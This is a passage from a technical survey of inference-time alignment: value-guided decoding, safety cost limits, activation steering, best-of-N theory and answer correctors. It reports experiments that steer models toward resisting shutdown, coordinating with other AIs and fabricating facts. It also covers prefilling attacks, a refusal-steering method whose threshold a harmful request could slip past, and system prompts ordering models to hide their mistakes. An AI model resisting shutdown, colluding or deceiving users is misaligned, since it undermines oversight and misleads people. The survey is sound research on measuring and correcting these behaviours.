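Like Nudging, Hu and colleagues' Sparse Inference-time Alignment (SIA) intervenes only where the language model is uncertain. It uses a value model at tokens where the language model's entropy, a measure of how widely probability is spread over the possible next tokens, exceeds a threshold. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.33 nats, and four equally likely tokens give 1.39. The best threshold was usually about 1.

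The researchers also changed how the value model learns. The usual loss, as in FUDGE, pushes the prediction at every token toward the final reward. They found that a model trained this way gave nearly the same value to every token after the first few. Their loss requires only that the average of the predictions match the final reward, so predictions for individual tokens can differ. This loss does not guarantee that a particular prediction equals the expected reward, but in tests the model was better at finding nonsense or repetition that the researchers had inserted into an answer.

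Steering between 20% and 80% of tokens generally worked best, and steering more often brought no further gain or made answers worse. Choosing the same number of tokens at random worked less well. Hu and colleagues compared base models that used their method with the developers' official fine-tuned versions. The table shows GPT-4o's scores out of 10 for 100 requests of each kind.

| Model | Requests | Base | Base, every token steered | Base with SIA | Official fine-tuned |
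|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Harmful | 3.27 | 8.11 | 8.17 | 5.61 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Ordinary | 6.66 | 6.89 | 6.97 | 6.95 |
| Qwen3-4B | Harmful | 6.63 | 9.56 | 9.34 | 8.84 |
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 7.17 | 7.18 | 7.69 | 7.62 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmful | 1.53 | 5.49 | 5.33 | 9.04 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ordinary | 3.99 | 6.09 | 6.25 | 7.37 |

In most of the Qwen3 tests, steering 20% to 40% of tokens was enough to match the fine-tuned model. The study's main judge was a reward model from the same Skywork series as the one used to train the value model, so the GPT-4o scores are better evidence. They show the same overall pattern, although steering beats the fine-tuned Qwen3 models by only a tiny margin on ordinary requests.

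The Llama results show that the method's success depends heavily on the base model. Hu and colleagues found that Llama's base models often repeated themselves or copied the question. The Qwen3 base models already wrote organized answers, and in one example Qwen3-4B refused a hacking request and called itself "an AI language model programmed by OpenAI". Its pretraining text had evidently included conversations with an assistant, so the method was drawing out behavior the model had already learned.

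Steering every token with a value model as large as the language model adds about ten passes through the value model per token. Steering only 20% of tokens adds an average of about two passes per token, and this was roughly as good as writing eight complete answers and choosing the best. The value model must also stay in memory, which roughly doubles memory use when the two models are the same size.

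*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) also uses uncertainty, but its method, GGRO, can suggest tokens that the language model would be unlikely to choose. When the entropy passes a threshold, GGRO computes the gradient of the reward, which shows how the score would change with a different token at that position. It inserts the token that would raise the reward most according to the gradient, then lets the model continue to the next uncertain point. It tries each segment a few times and keeps the version with the highest reward.

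The researchers tested GGRO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through alignment training. In the safety test, an attacker wrote the beginning of a harmful answer and the model had to continue it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored helpfulness, and it was unrelated to the Skywork reward model that guided the text.

| Method | Successful attacks | Helpfulness score | Minutes for 100 helpfulness prompts | Minutes for 100 hard exam questions |
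|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 54.0% | 8.03 | – | – |
| ARGS | 43.1% | 8.12 | 212 | 1,455 |
| Chunk-based search | 34.9% | 8.39 | 327 | 1,860 |
| CARDS | 35.6% | 8.41 | 92 | 528 |
| Best of 64 finished answers | 34.3% | 8.67 | 201 | 1,293 |
| GGRO | 26.2% | 8.75 | 252 | 367 |

GGRO's clearest advantage was in safety, and much of it came from the gradient. Without the gradient, 38% of attacks succeeded, compared with 26% for the full method in the same test. Setting the threshold so that GGRO inserted tokens at about 10% of positions gave the best balance of safety and speed. On a 3B model with a weaker reward model, GGRO reduced successful attacks only from 67.8% to 59.4%, about the same as CARDS. The main comparison did not include DPO or RLHF, so it shows what GGRO adds to a fine-tuned model but not whether GGRO could replace fine-tuning.

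### Setting a limit on harm

A single reward hides the balance between helpfulness and safety, which developers usually set by trial and error. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, let the developer set a limit on harm instead. Their method, LARA, uses a reward model r for helpfulness and a cost model c for harm, and combines them:

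r_λ(x,y) = r(x,y) − λ · c(x,y)

The developer chooses the highest acceptable average cost, τ, and a program finds the λ that meets it. The average cost under the tilted distribution never rises as λ grows, so the program can raise λ when the cost is above τ and lower it when the cost is below. In the toy case with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, suppose that answer C has a cost of 1 and the others have none. At β = 1 and λ = 0, the average cost is 0.34, the probability of C. Reducing it to 0.1 requires a λ of about 1.55.

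In practice, the program estimates the average cost from several sampled answers to each of a small set of prompts. The limit applies to the average, so an individual answer can still be very harmful. The derivation assumes that the reward applies to whole answers. When ARGS or controlled decoding uses r_λ token by token, λ is only a reasonable guess, and the average cost may exceed the limit.

Chittepu and colleagues tested LARA on Llama-3.2-3B, which they had first fine-tuned to follow instructions. They compared it with Safe-RLHF and SafeDPO, versions of RLHF and DPO that take harm into account. GPT-4o mini and a set of public reward and cost models scored answers to 1,024 prompts. The public models came from the developers of the preference data used to train LARA's own models, so their scores probably reflect some of the same standards.

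Safe-RLHF gave the best balance of helpfulness and safety according to both the first judges and GPT-4o mini. Among the methods that left the weights unchanged, sampling complete answers and choosing the one with the highest r_λ worked best. It was more helpful than SafeDPO according to the first judges and about equal to it according to GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini's scores hardly changed with λ, perhaps because it tended to give an answer similar scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. The correlation between its two scores was 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the first judges.

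Token-by-token guidance did worse. The reward and cost models scored ARGS, PARGS and controlled decoding as safer but less helpful than the model without guidance. Of the three, controlled decoding was the strongest when GPT-4o mini was the judge and the safest under the other judges. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to its value function, which estimates the reward still to come, whereas ARGS scores fragments with a reward model meant for whole answers and PARGS relies on the assumption that good answers have good openings.

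## During decoding: adding directions to the model's activations

The methods in the last two sections correct the probabilities a network outputs, while activation steering changes the computation that produces them. Steering relies on the idea that a behavior, such as refusing or flattering, can correspond to a direction in the network's activations (its internal numbers), so that shifting the activations along this direction strengthens or weakens the behavior.

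A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-2-7B), and passes it through a series of layers (32 in that model). Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The model computes the next token's logits from the vector that leaves the last layer. Most steering methods change the residual stream's values, or activations, at one or a few layers.

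The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent many concepts, such as sentiment and truthfulness, as directions in their activations. Ostermann and colleagues cite evidence for it, and argue that steering needs it to be only roughly true where a developer intervenes, not for every concept and layer.

### The basic recipe

To compute a steering vector v, a developer records the activations h at a chosen layer on two contrasting sets of examples and subtracts one average from the other:

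v = (mean of h on examples with the behavior) − (mean of h on examples without it)

While the model generates text, a program replaces h with h + αv. A positive α strengthens the behavior, a negative α weakens it, and the size of α determines how much.

Suppose the activations had only two numbers. Three requests that the model refuses give (4, 2), (5, 3) and (6, 4), and three that it answers give (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 3) and (2, 2), so v = (3, 1). Suppose also that the model begins with either "Sorry" or "Sure", and that the logit of "Sorry" exceeds that of "Sure" by the first number minus the second. For a new request with activations (2, 3), steering has this effect:

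| α | Activations | Lead of "Sorry" | Probability of "Sorry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 2) | −3 | 5% |
| 0 | (2, 3) | −1 | 27% |
| 1 | (5, 4) | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | (8, 5) | 3 | 95% |

The second number changes too. If later layers also use that number to set how formal the answer is, steering toward refusal makes the answer more formal, whether or not the developer wants that. The later layers of a real model are also more complicated than this, so developers have to find a good layer and a good α by trial and error.

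### Contrasting pairs of answers

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) reduced the noise in the vector by using hundreds of paired examples. Both examples in a pair contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the final letter, which selected either the answer that shows the behavior or the opposite answer. They recorded the activations at that letter, averaged the differences over all the pairs to get the vector, and added it at every position after the user's prompt.

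The researchers tried steering at every layer, and it worked best a little before the middle of the network, around layer 13 in the 7B model. The table shows results for Llama-2-13B-chat on 50 new questions per behavior. Each figure is the average probability of the answer that shows the behavior, when the system prompt told the model to show that behavior.

| Behavior | No intervention | Vector | System prompt | Both |
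|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting changes to itself | 57% | 83% | 79% | 93% |
| Inventing facts | 54% | 78% | 52% | 87% |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 49% | 66% | 81% | 94% |
| Resisting shutdown and similar threats | 35% | 63% | 52% | 78% |
| Coordinating with other AIs | 22% | 39% | 34% | 54% |
| Refusing requests | 78% | 86% | 95% | 92% |
| Flattering the user | 63% | 60% | 67% | 63% |

The vector had a larger effect than the system prompt on four of the seven behaviors, and combining the two worked best on five. The vector did not increase flattery in this test, though it did in the 7B model's open-ended answers. Larger multipliers lowered the quality of open-ended answers, so the researchers limited the vector's strength.

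Fine-tuning on the same questions also worked well on the multiple-choice test. But training on the flattery questions did not affect open-ended answers, whereas the steering vectors did for every behavior. Computing a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor, and fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. At this scale, neither amount of computation would matter much to a developer.

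### Steering selected attention heads

Each layer contains attention heads, small components that gather information from earlier tokens. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, steered only the heads whose activations best distinguished true answers from false ones:

1. They ran LLaMA-7B on questions from TruthfulQA paired with true and false answers, and recorded the output of every head at the last token.
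2. For each head, they trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell the true answers from the false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best was right 83% of the time.
3. They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and computed the difference between the average activations for true and false answers.
4. While the model wrote, they shifted each of these heads along its direction by 15 times the standard deviation of its activations in that direction.

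The researchers compared this method with others that used the same 5% of the questions. The combined score is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, which penalizes a model that keeps replying "I have no comment".

| Method | True answers | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B alone | 31.6% | 30.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 47.1% | 36.1% |
| Steering | 49.1% | 43.5% |
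| Examples in the prompt | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Examples and steering | 53.5% | 51.4% |

Steering beat fine-tuning but not a prompt with examples. It worked better on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions, where the combined score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. Stronger steering made answers more truthful but also made the model decline to comment more often. The same directions slightly improved accuracy on three other tests of knowledge, so their benefit was not limited to TruthfulQA.

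This method adds the same numbers at every step, so it takes almost no extra computation. A developer can also store the numbers permanently in the model's bias terms, which are part of its weights, as Li and colleagues did in an edited Llama 2 model they released. The same intervention can therefore count as training-free or as a change to the weights, depending on where the developer stores the numbers.

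### Steering in either direction

Adding a fixed refusal vector makes a model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones with alarming words, such as "How do I kill the lights?" *SCANS* (Cao, Yang and Zhao, 2024) instead steers the model toward or away from refusal depending on the request.

The refusal vector is the average activation on 64 harmful questions minus the average on 64 harmless ones. The layers to steer were chosen by checking which output tokens the vector favored. In layers 10 to 20 of Llama-2-7B-chat, the top tokens included "rejected", "impossible" and "cannot", while those in earlier and later layers had no clear link to refusal, so only the middle layers were steered.

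The method then handles each request in three steps:

1. A program adds a compliant opening, such as "Sure", to the request. It records how the activations change between the end of the request and the end of the opening.
2. It compares this change with the average change for the 64 harmful questions, using cosine similarity. This measures how closely two vectors point the same way, from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction.
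3. If the similarity is below a threshold, the program treats the request as harmless and subtracts the refusal vector. Otherwise, it adds the vector.

The method can help because a cautious model's activations can look much the same for a harmful request and a harmless one that it is about to refuse. In tests on four chat models, the method greatly reduced mistaken refusals. Its weak point is the threshold test, because if a harmful request passes as harmless, the method steers the model away from refusing it.

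### The case for steering

Supporters say that steering takes little computation, needs little data, and has an adjustable strength, which a prompt lacks. Their most distinctive argument is that it acts on the internal cause of a behavior instead of on the wording of the prompt. Li and colleagues found that their probes' accuracy at telling true answers from false ones was about 40 percentage points higher than the model's accuracy at answering the questions. They concluded that the activations contained information about truth that the model did not use in its answers. The size of this gap is misleading, however, because a probe can be right half the time by guessing, while a model that has to write an answer cannot.

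Acting on the cause should matter most when the instructions themselves are the problem. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. In the first set of tests, the system prompt told the model that it had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and ordered it to deflect questions about the mistake. An affected user then asked what had happened. In the second set, the system prompt made the model dismissive toward people in distress.

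Herbster and colleagues found the honesty direction from 50 scenarios, using the model's own answers under honest and dishonest instructions. Adding a fixed vector ignores how much of the behavior the model already shows, as *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out, so Herbster's team measured how far each token's activations lay along the honesty direction and steered only the tokens below a boundary m between honest and dishonest answers. One version moves such a token to a fixed point typical of honest answers. The other reflects it across the boundary, from position ρ to 2m − ρ at normal strength. With m = 2, a token at 0.5 moves to 3.5, one at 1.9 moves only to 2.1, and one at 3 stays where it is.

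The selective steering methods and the fixed vector all substantially restored honesty and compassion on Llama. The fixed vector lowered scores on three tests of general ability and made the model repeat itself more in long conversations. Reflection largely avoided both problems. Moving tokens to a fixed point did nearly as well but reduced Llama's general ability when the goal was honesty.

The same honesty direction also worked in situations unlike those used to find it. On MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, Llama's honesty score rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with the fixed point and 75.5% with reflection. The direction came from the original model, but it also raised the score of a version that had become less honest after fine-tuning on risky financial advice, from 46.2% to 79.4% and 74.6%, respectively. In the game *Among Us*, where some players must deceive the rest, steering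 the deceivers toward honesty raised the other side's win rate from 49% to 95% and 80%, respectively. The effect was strong, but it applied to lying in a game as well as to lying about a security flaw.

These are the best results for steering toward a value instead of a topic, and they come from fairly large models. The main experiments compared steering only with the unsteered model under good and bad instructions, so they don't show whether fine-tuning, or an honest instruction placed after the hostile one, would have worked as well. Another language model scored the answers in the main tests.

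### Comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning

Broader comparisons have been less favorable. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested how well methods could get the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into answers to ordinary requests. It covered 500 concepts, and each method could use up to 144 examples per concept, half of them containing the concept.

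A language model scored every answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which were use of the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c), or 0 if any of them is 0. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5. An answer that is full of bridges but ignores the request scores 0. The researchers chose the steering strength for each concept on half of the requests and tested it on the rest. The table shows each model's average score across two layers.

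| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT (a trained change to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 (a trained steering vector) | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference between averages | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Four other ways of finding a vector averaged 0.13 or less. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, without labeled examples, and expresses each activation as a combination of a few of them. Another model then writes a label for each feature.

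Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, although it leaves the original weights unchanged and edits activations. If it is counted as steering, a steering method takes second place. Apart from LoReFT and ReFT-r1, the methods that act on activations did much worse. Training alone does not explain this gap, because a vector trained directly on the example answers came last, with an average score of 0.03. The difference between average activations was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept, so a direction that reliably identifies a concept may still be poor at producing it.

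Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replied in *Steering LLMs?* that the benchmark had underrated sparse autoencoders by relying on poor labels. They matched features to the tags people had put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, kept the best matches and chose a steering strength for each feature. Steering Gemma-2-9B with features from several of these forums scored about as well as LoRA had in the original study, but not as well as prompting.

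Some of this improvement may have come from the new labels being easier targets, since prompting also scored higher with them. The LoRA score came from the original concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen argue that easier labels can't explain all of the improvement, because the gap in concept score between steering and prompting mostly closed. They also found that the judge gave a concept score of 0 to some answers that clearly contained the right topic. Even so, they describe steering with features as "controlled" damage to the model, which makes it less useful in a product than in research.

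Prompting has an advantage in this comparison because chat models are trained to follow instructions. Its lead also grew with model size, while the simple vector methods hardly improved. But making a model mention a bridge is very different from making it honest, and AxBench doesn't test steering against prompts that oppose it, as the experiments with hostile system prompts did.

A fixed vector may also be a crude imitation of what a prompt does. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, compared a model's activations for the same answer with and without a steering prompt. The prompt changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. They therefore trained a small probe to set the strength of the vector separately for each token:

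h′ = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · v

Training adjusts w, b and v until the steered activations resemble those the prompt produces, or until the model gives the prompted answers a high probability. The model then no longer needs the prompt, as with OpenAI's and Anthropic's training on written principles. The best versions compared favorably with prompting on AxBench.

### Effect against side effects

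AxBench measures damage only through relevance and fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods on the same two Gemma-2 models using SteerScope, a wider set of 15 metrics that adds tests of knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to attack. The paper plots how strongly each method expressed the target concept against its average loss on 11 measures of side effects.

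Any activation method that had a stronger effect than the prompt written by another model also had greater side effects. Heyman and Vandeputte's method, applied at every layer, beat this prompt on AxBench's overall score but not on this comparison of effect and side effects. The next table, which covers 50 concepts on Gemma-2-2B, shows why. The first three columns show changes on scales from 0 to 2. The last shows how much of the overall improvement remained when the requests were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English.

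| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| Per-token strengths, every layer | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| LoReFT | 1.21 | 0.42 | 0.04 | 79% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Difference between averages | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

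In the other languages, adding the difference between averages made the model express the concept just as strongly, but relevance and fluency fell more than twice as much. A test in only the original language would miss this additional damage.

The results also qualify the claim that steering needs little data. The difference between averages kept much of its effect with only a few examples, but that effect was weak even with more. The strongest methods needed more examples to approach their full effect.

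The main result weights all 11 side effects equally, so a developer who cares mostly about one might rank the methods differently. Some steering methods did better than prompting on some individual measures. Yang and colleagues still see a use for steering when a developer needs a stronger effect than a prompt can give and accepts the losses. As in AxBench, the models were small, the targets were concepts, and a language model (GPT-4o mini) scored concept use, relevance and fluency.

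### Can developers predict the side effects?

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) examined behaviors instead of topics. They steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B toward one behavior at a time, at five strengths, and had a language model rate the answers for 67 behaviors on a scale from 1 to 4. Each steered model produced about 128,000 answers.

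Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behavior. The typical effect was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points, but the strongest exceeded one point on Gemma-3-4B. A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. Steering tended to make answers either more elaborate or more terse, and many other behaviors changed as a result. These findings weaken the argument that steering makes precise, local changes.

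Comparing steering vectors is an unreliable way to check for side effects, though developers sometimes do it on the assumption that vectors pointing in similar directions have similar effects. The side effects between two behaviors often depend on which one is steered. On Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, while steering toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. When two behaviors affected each other, the effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. Cosine similarity has only one value for each pair of vectors, so it can't predict both of these effects correctly. Even the best measure of similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A vector that looked unrelated to the refusal direction could still change how often the model refused.

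Ong and colleagues developed a way to forecast the effects of steering using only unsteered answers, about 1,300 to 2,000 per model. From these they learned a matrix W, which estimates how a change at the steered layer affects activations a few layers later, and a probe r for each behavior, which detects that behavior in the later activations. The predicted effect of a steering vector v on a behavior is the dot product of Wv and r. A positive result means the behavior should increase.

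For the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was less useful for predicting an effect's size. A developer could use it to decide which behaviors to test before deployment, but it can't replace the tests, because 22% to 32% of these direction predictions were wrong.

The measurements depend on the judge. A second language model agreed closely with the first, but blind human ratings reproduced its ordering on only 4 of 15 prominent behaviors. Users may therefore notice different side effects from those in the study.

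## After decoding: choosing, filtering and rewriting finished answers

The methods in this section choose among finished answers, rewrite them, or block them, whereas steering and reweighting tokens happen before the answer is complete. Supporters argue that alignment belongs at the end because judging an answer is usually easier than producing one. Reward models also suit this stage because they learn from complete answers. A program that only reads finished text can work with almost any model, including one whose weights and token probabilities are hidden.

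### Best-of-N

The simplest way to choose is best-of-N sampling:

1. The reference model writes N answers to the same prompt, each sampled independently.
2. A reward model scores every answer.
3. A program returns the answer with the highest score and discards the rest.

*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that if people's preferences change, the developer only has to update the reward model. A fine-tuned model would need retraining.

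In the toy case with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the best of four samples is answer C unless none of the four is C, which has probability 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. The probability of C therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.34, while that of B becomes 0.53 and that of A becomes 0.13. The average reward rises from 0.5 to 1.21, with a KL divergence of 0.52 nats. A tilted distribution with the same divergence would have an average reward of 1.26, so best-of-4 comes close to the ideal without computing Z or any soft values.

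Two short formulas describe the method when rewards are continuous and no two answers tie. Let u be an answer's quantile, the share of the reference model's answers that score lower. For a single sample, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of N samples, it has the density N·u^(N−1), which is concentrated near 1. The average logarithm of this density is the KL divergence from the reference model:

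KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The win rate is the probability that the chosen answer scores higher than one additional sample. All N + 1 samples come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best. The chosen answer loses only if the additional sample is the best, so the win rate is N/(N + 1).

| N | KL divergence | Win rate over a single sample |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 80% |
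| 16 | 1.84 nats | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 nats | 98% |

These win rates use the same reward model that chose the answer, so people might prefer the chosen answers much less often. The benefit of extra samples also shrinks quickly. Going from 16 to 64 samples takes four times as much computation and adds about four percentage points to the win rate. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) reports that, in earlier experiments, the reward grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence for both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. By that rule, using 64 samples instead of 4 would slightly more than double the improvement in reward.

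### Why the KL formula is only an upper bound

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the KL formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers. If one has a reward of 1 and the other 0, best-of-N returns the worse answer with probability 1/2^N. As N grows, the method almost always returns the better answer and its divergence approaches log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while the formula's value rises without limit. The win rate levels off at 75%, because half of the comparisons are ties.

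The formula is accurate when the N samples are almost certain to differ, as with long, open-ended answers, but it overstates the divergence when the model often gives the same answer. For a question such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found that the formula's value was already well above the true divergence at N ≈ 20. Studies that used the formula therefore overstated how far best-of-N had moved from the reference model, which made it look less efficient than it was.

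### How close best-of-N comes to the optimum

Best-of-N can approach the tilted distribution under some conditions, although it isn't designed to. In *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) proved that best-of-N and ideal reinforcement learning with a KL limit become equivalent as answers get longer, if N is the exponential of the allowed divergence. Their proof assumes that the model chooses each token independently, which real language models don't do, and that the reward is a sum over tokens, which isn't true of many rewards.

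*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, October 2026) extends the result to models where each token depends on a limited number of earlier ones. The reward still has to be a sum of local scores, and the required N is impractically large. If the aligned model may diverge by 0.1 nats per token, a 100-token answer needs e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 samples. The guarantee also covers only the average difference per token, so the difference over a whole answer could still be large.

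Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, explain the similarity without relying on long answers. Best-of-N gives essentially the same result as RLHF with rewards transformed by a suitable function that changes the gaps between them but keeps their order. When there are no ties, one such function is log u, the logarithm of the reward's quantile. With this as the reward and β = 1/(N − 1), the tilted distribution has exactly the density N·u^(N−1). Gui and colleagues conclude that best-of-N has essentially the best possible win rate for its KL divergence. Best-of-N can still fall short on average reward, as in the toy case, because it ignores how much better one answer is than another.

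Whether best-of-N is optimal depends on the measure. An earlier analysis judged it suboptimal for average true reward. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that win rate is the more natural measure when rewards are not simply right or wrong, since reward models are trained on comparisons and nobody observes the true reward. Best-of-N also uses only the order of the scores, so doubling them all changes nothing. Sriraman and Block prove that no other way of sampling and scoring answers does fundamentally better on win rate than best-of-N with a well-chosen N, provided the reward model usually ranks pairs of typical answers correctly. But N must not be too large, because with an imperfect reward model, a larger N makes it more likely that the chosen answer scores well because of the model's errors.

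A different rule, rewind-and-repeat, samples answers until one's score passes a threshold. If a quarter of the reference model's answers pass, the method needs four samples on average and wins 87.5% of comparisons, with a divergence of 1.39 nats. Best-of-10 has almost the same divergence and wins 91%, but always needs ten samples. Beirami and colleagues conclude that best-of-N stays closer to the reference model for a given win rate, while rewind-and-repeat raises the reward more for a given amount of computation.

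Experiments with reward-guided decoding also support waiting until answers are complete. Mudgal et al. and Chittepu et al. both got better results from choosing among complete answers than from guiding partial ones.

### Asking a model to revise its own answer

Choosing works only if at least one sample is good, but rewriting can start from a single bad answer. In self-critique, a program prompts the model to identify problems in its own answer, often by reference to a written principle, and then to revise it. If the bank's chatbot has recommended a fund, the model might note in its critique that the bank does not allow investment advice, then revise the answer to explain how funds work and suggest speaking to an adviser. The program can repeat the cycle.

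A model can be prompted to critique and revise its own answer, which needs no training and no second model. *Aligner* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2024) names three methods of this type: Self-Refine, Self-Critique and Constitutional AI. The paper used the Constitutional AI prompts only at run time, without the training that normally goes with them. Its own trained corrector did better than these prompts and Self-Critique on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The paper also notes that self-critique usually takes several exchanges, which adds delay and fills the context window.

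In self-critique, a model checks its own answer for mistakes. This is reasonable when a mistake breaks a rule stated in the critique prompt, since the model can compare the text with the rule. Wrong facts and calculations are harder to find because rereading the answer adds no new information. A model that wrote a wrong fact will probably repeat the error when checking, and it may also replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

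Training-Free GRPO gives indirect evidence of this problem, because its lessons helped much less when the model had to judge its own attempts without the correct answers. The model used the lessons on later problems rather than to revise an answer, but drawing lessons and revising both depend on recognizing which attempts are right.

### Aligner: a separate model that learns to correct

Ji and colleagues trained a small model to rewrite the answers of other models. They argue that a corrector can be small because it only has to improve an existing answer rather than work out how to answer the question.

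To make the training data, they collected about 27,000 questions and had several open models answer them. GPT-4, Llama-2-70B-chat and human annotators then revised the answers according to principles of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, leaving those that already met the principles unchanged. This produced 50,000 examples, each with a question x, an original answer y_o and a corrected answer y_c. Training minimizes

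L = −E[ log μ(y_c | y_o, x) ]

where μ is the corrector. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, except that the input includes the original answer. The researchers first trained the corrector on examples in which the right output was simply a copy of the original. This warm-up improved the final results, probably because a good corrector often has little to change.

They trained correctors with 2, 7 and 13 billion parameters and applied each one, without further training, to 11 models. The table shows how much the 7B corrector improved on the original answers, in percent. BeaverTails and HarmfulQA are sets of safety questions, and TruthfulQA tests factual reliability.

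| Model corrected | BeaverTails, helpful | BeaverTails, harmless | HarmfulQA, helpful | HarmfulQA, harmless | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 34.9% | 47.0% | 38.2% | 70.7% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4 | 18.6% | 25.8% | 16.3% | 28.0% | −1.2% |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | 5.2% | 2.4% | −6.6% | 4.1% | 9.1% |
| Average of all 11 | 27.6% | 21.2% | 16.1% | 26.4% | 4.0% |

Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, improved most. Llama-2-70B-chat was already cautious, and correction made it less helpful on HarmfulQA. The paper's headline improvement of 68.9% in helpfulness comes from two other datasets, which test empathy and reasoning about dialogue. On the two safety datasets, the average improvement was 21.9%.

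The GPT-4 results are the best evidence that correcting is easier than answering, since a much smaller model made GPT-4's answers safer and more helpful. In another test, the 2B corrector raised GPT-4 Turbo's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 55.0% to 58.3%. But on TruthfulQA, correctors of all three sizes slightly lowered GPT-4's score, by 0.2% to 1.2%. A small model can apparently learn what a good answer looks like, but it can't supply facts that neither model knows. GPT-4 also helped write the corrector's training data, so some of the improvement in weaker models may reflect what the corrector learned from GPT-4.

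A developer can train one corrector and use it with many models. Ji and colleagues estimate that aligning a 70B model with DPO takes 11.25 times the training resources of their 7B corrector, and RLHF 22.5 times. For a 7B model, they estimate ratios of only 1.125 and 2.25, so the saving is large only for large models. The corrector also adds computation to every answer, because it has to write the answer out again even when it changes nothing.

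*Stream Aligner* (2025) describes a version that corrects one sentence at a time. The corrector copies a good sentence or rewrites a bad one before the main model continues. This keeps an early mistake from affecting the rest of the answer, so the main model contributes more and the result depends less on the corrector's ability. Like CARDS, however, it acts before the answer is finished, so it cannot judge the whole text.

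### Turning scores into written criticism

Best-of-N uses a reward model only to choose, so the scores have no effect on what the language model writes. *Test-Time Preference Optimization* (2025) introduces a method, TPO, that feeds the scores back to the model as text:

1. The model writes several answers, and a reward model scores them. A program stores the answers with their scores.
2. The program shows the model a high-scoring and a low-scoring answer and asks it to explain the strengths of one and the weaknesses of the other. This explanation is called the "textual loss".
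3. The model turns the explanation into instructions for improvement, or the "textual gradient".
4. The model follows these instructions to write new answers, which the reward model scores.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 up to a fixed number of times and returns the answer with the highest score.

TPO borrows the terms "loss" and "gradient" from fine-tuning, where a program computes a loss and uses its gradient to update the weights. TPO changes only the text in the context. GEPA also turns scores into written advice, but it searches for one prompt that improves results across a whole task, whereas TPO starts over with each request.

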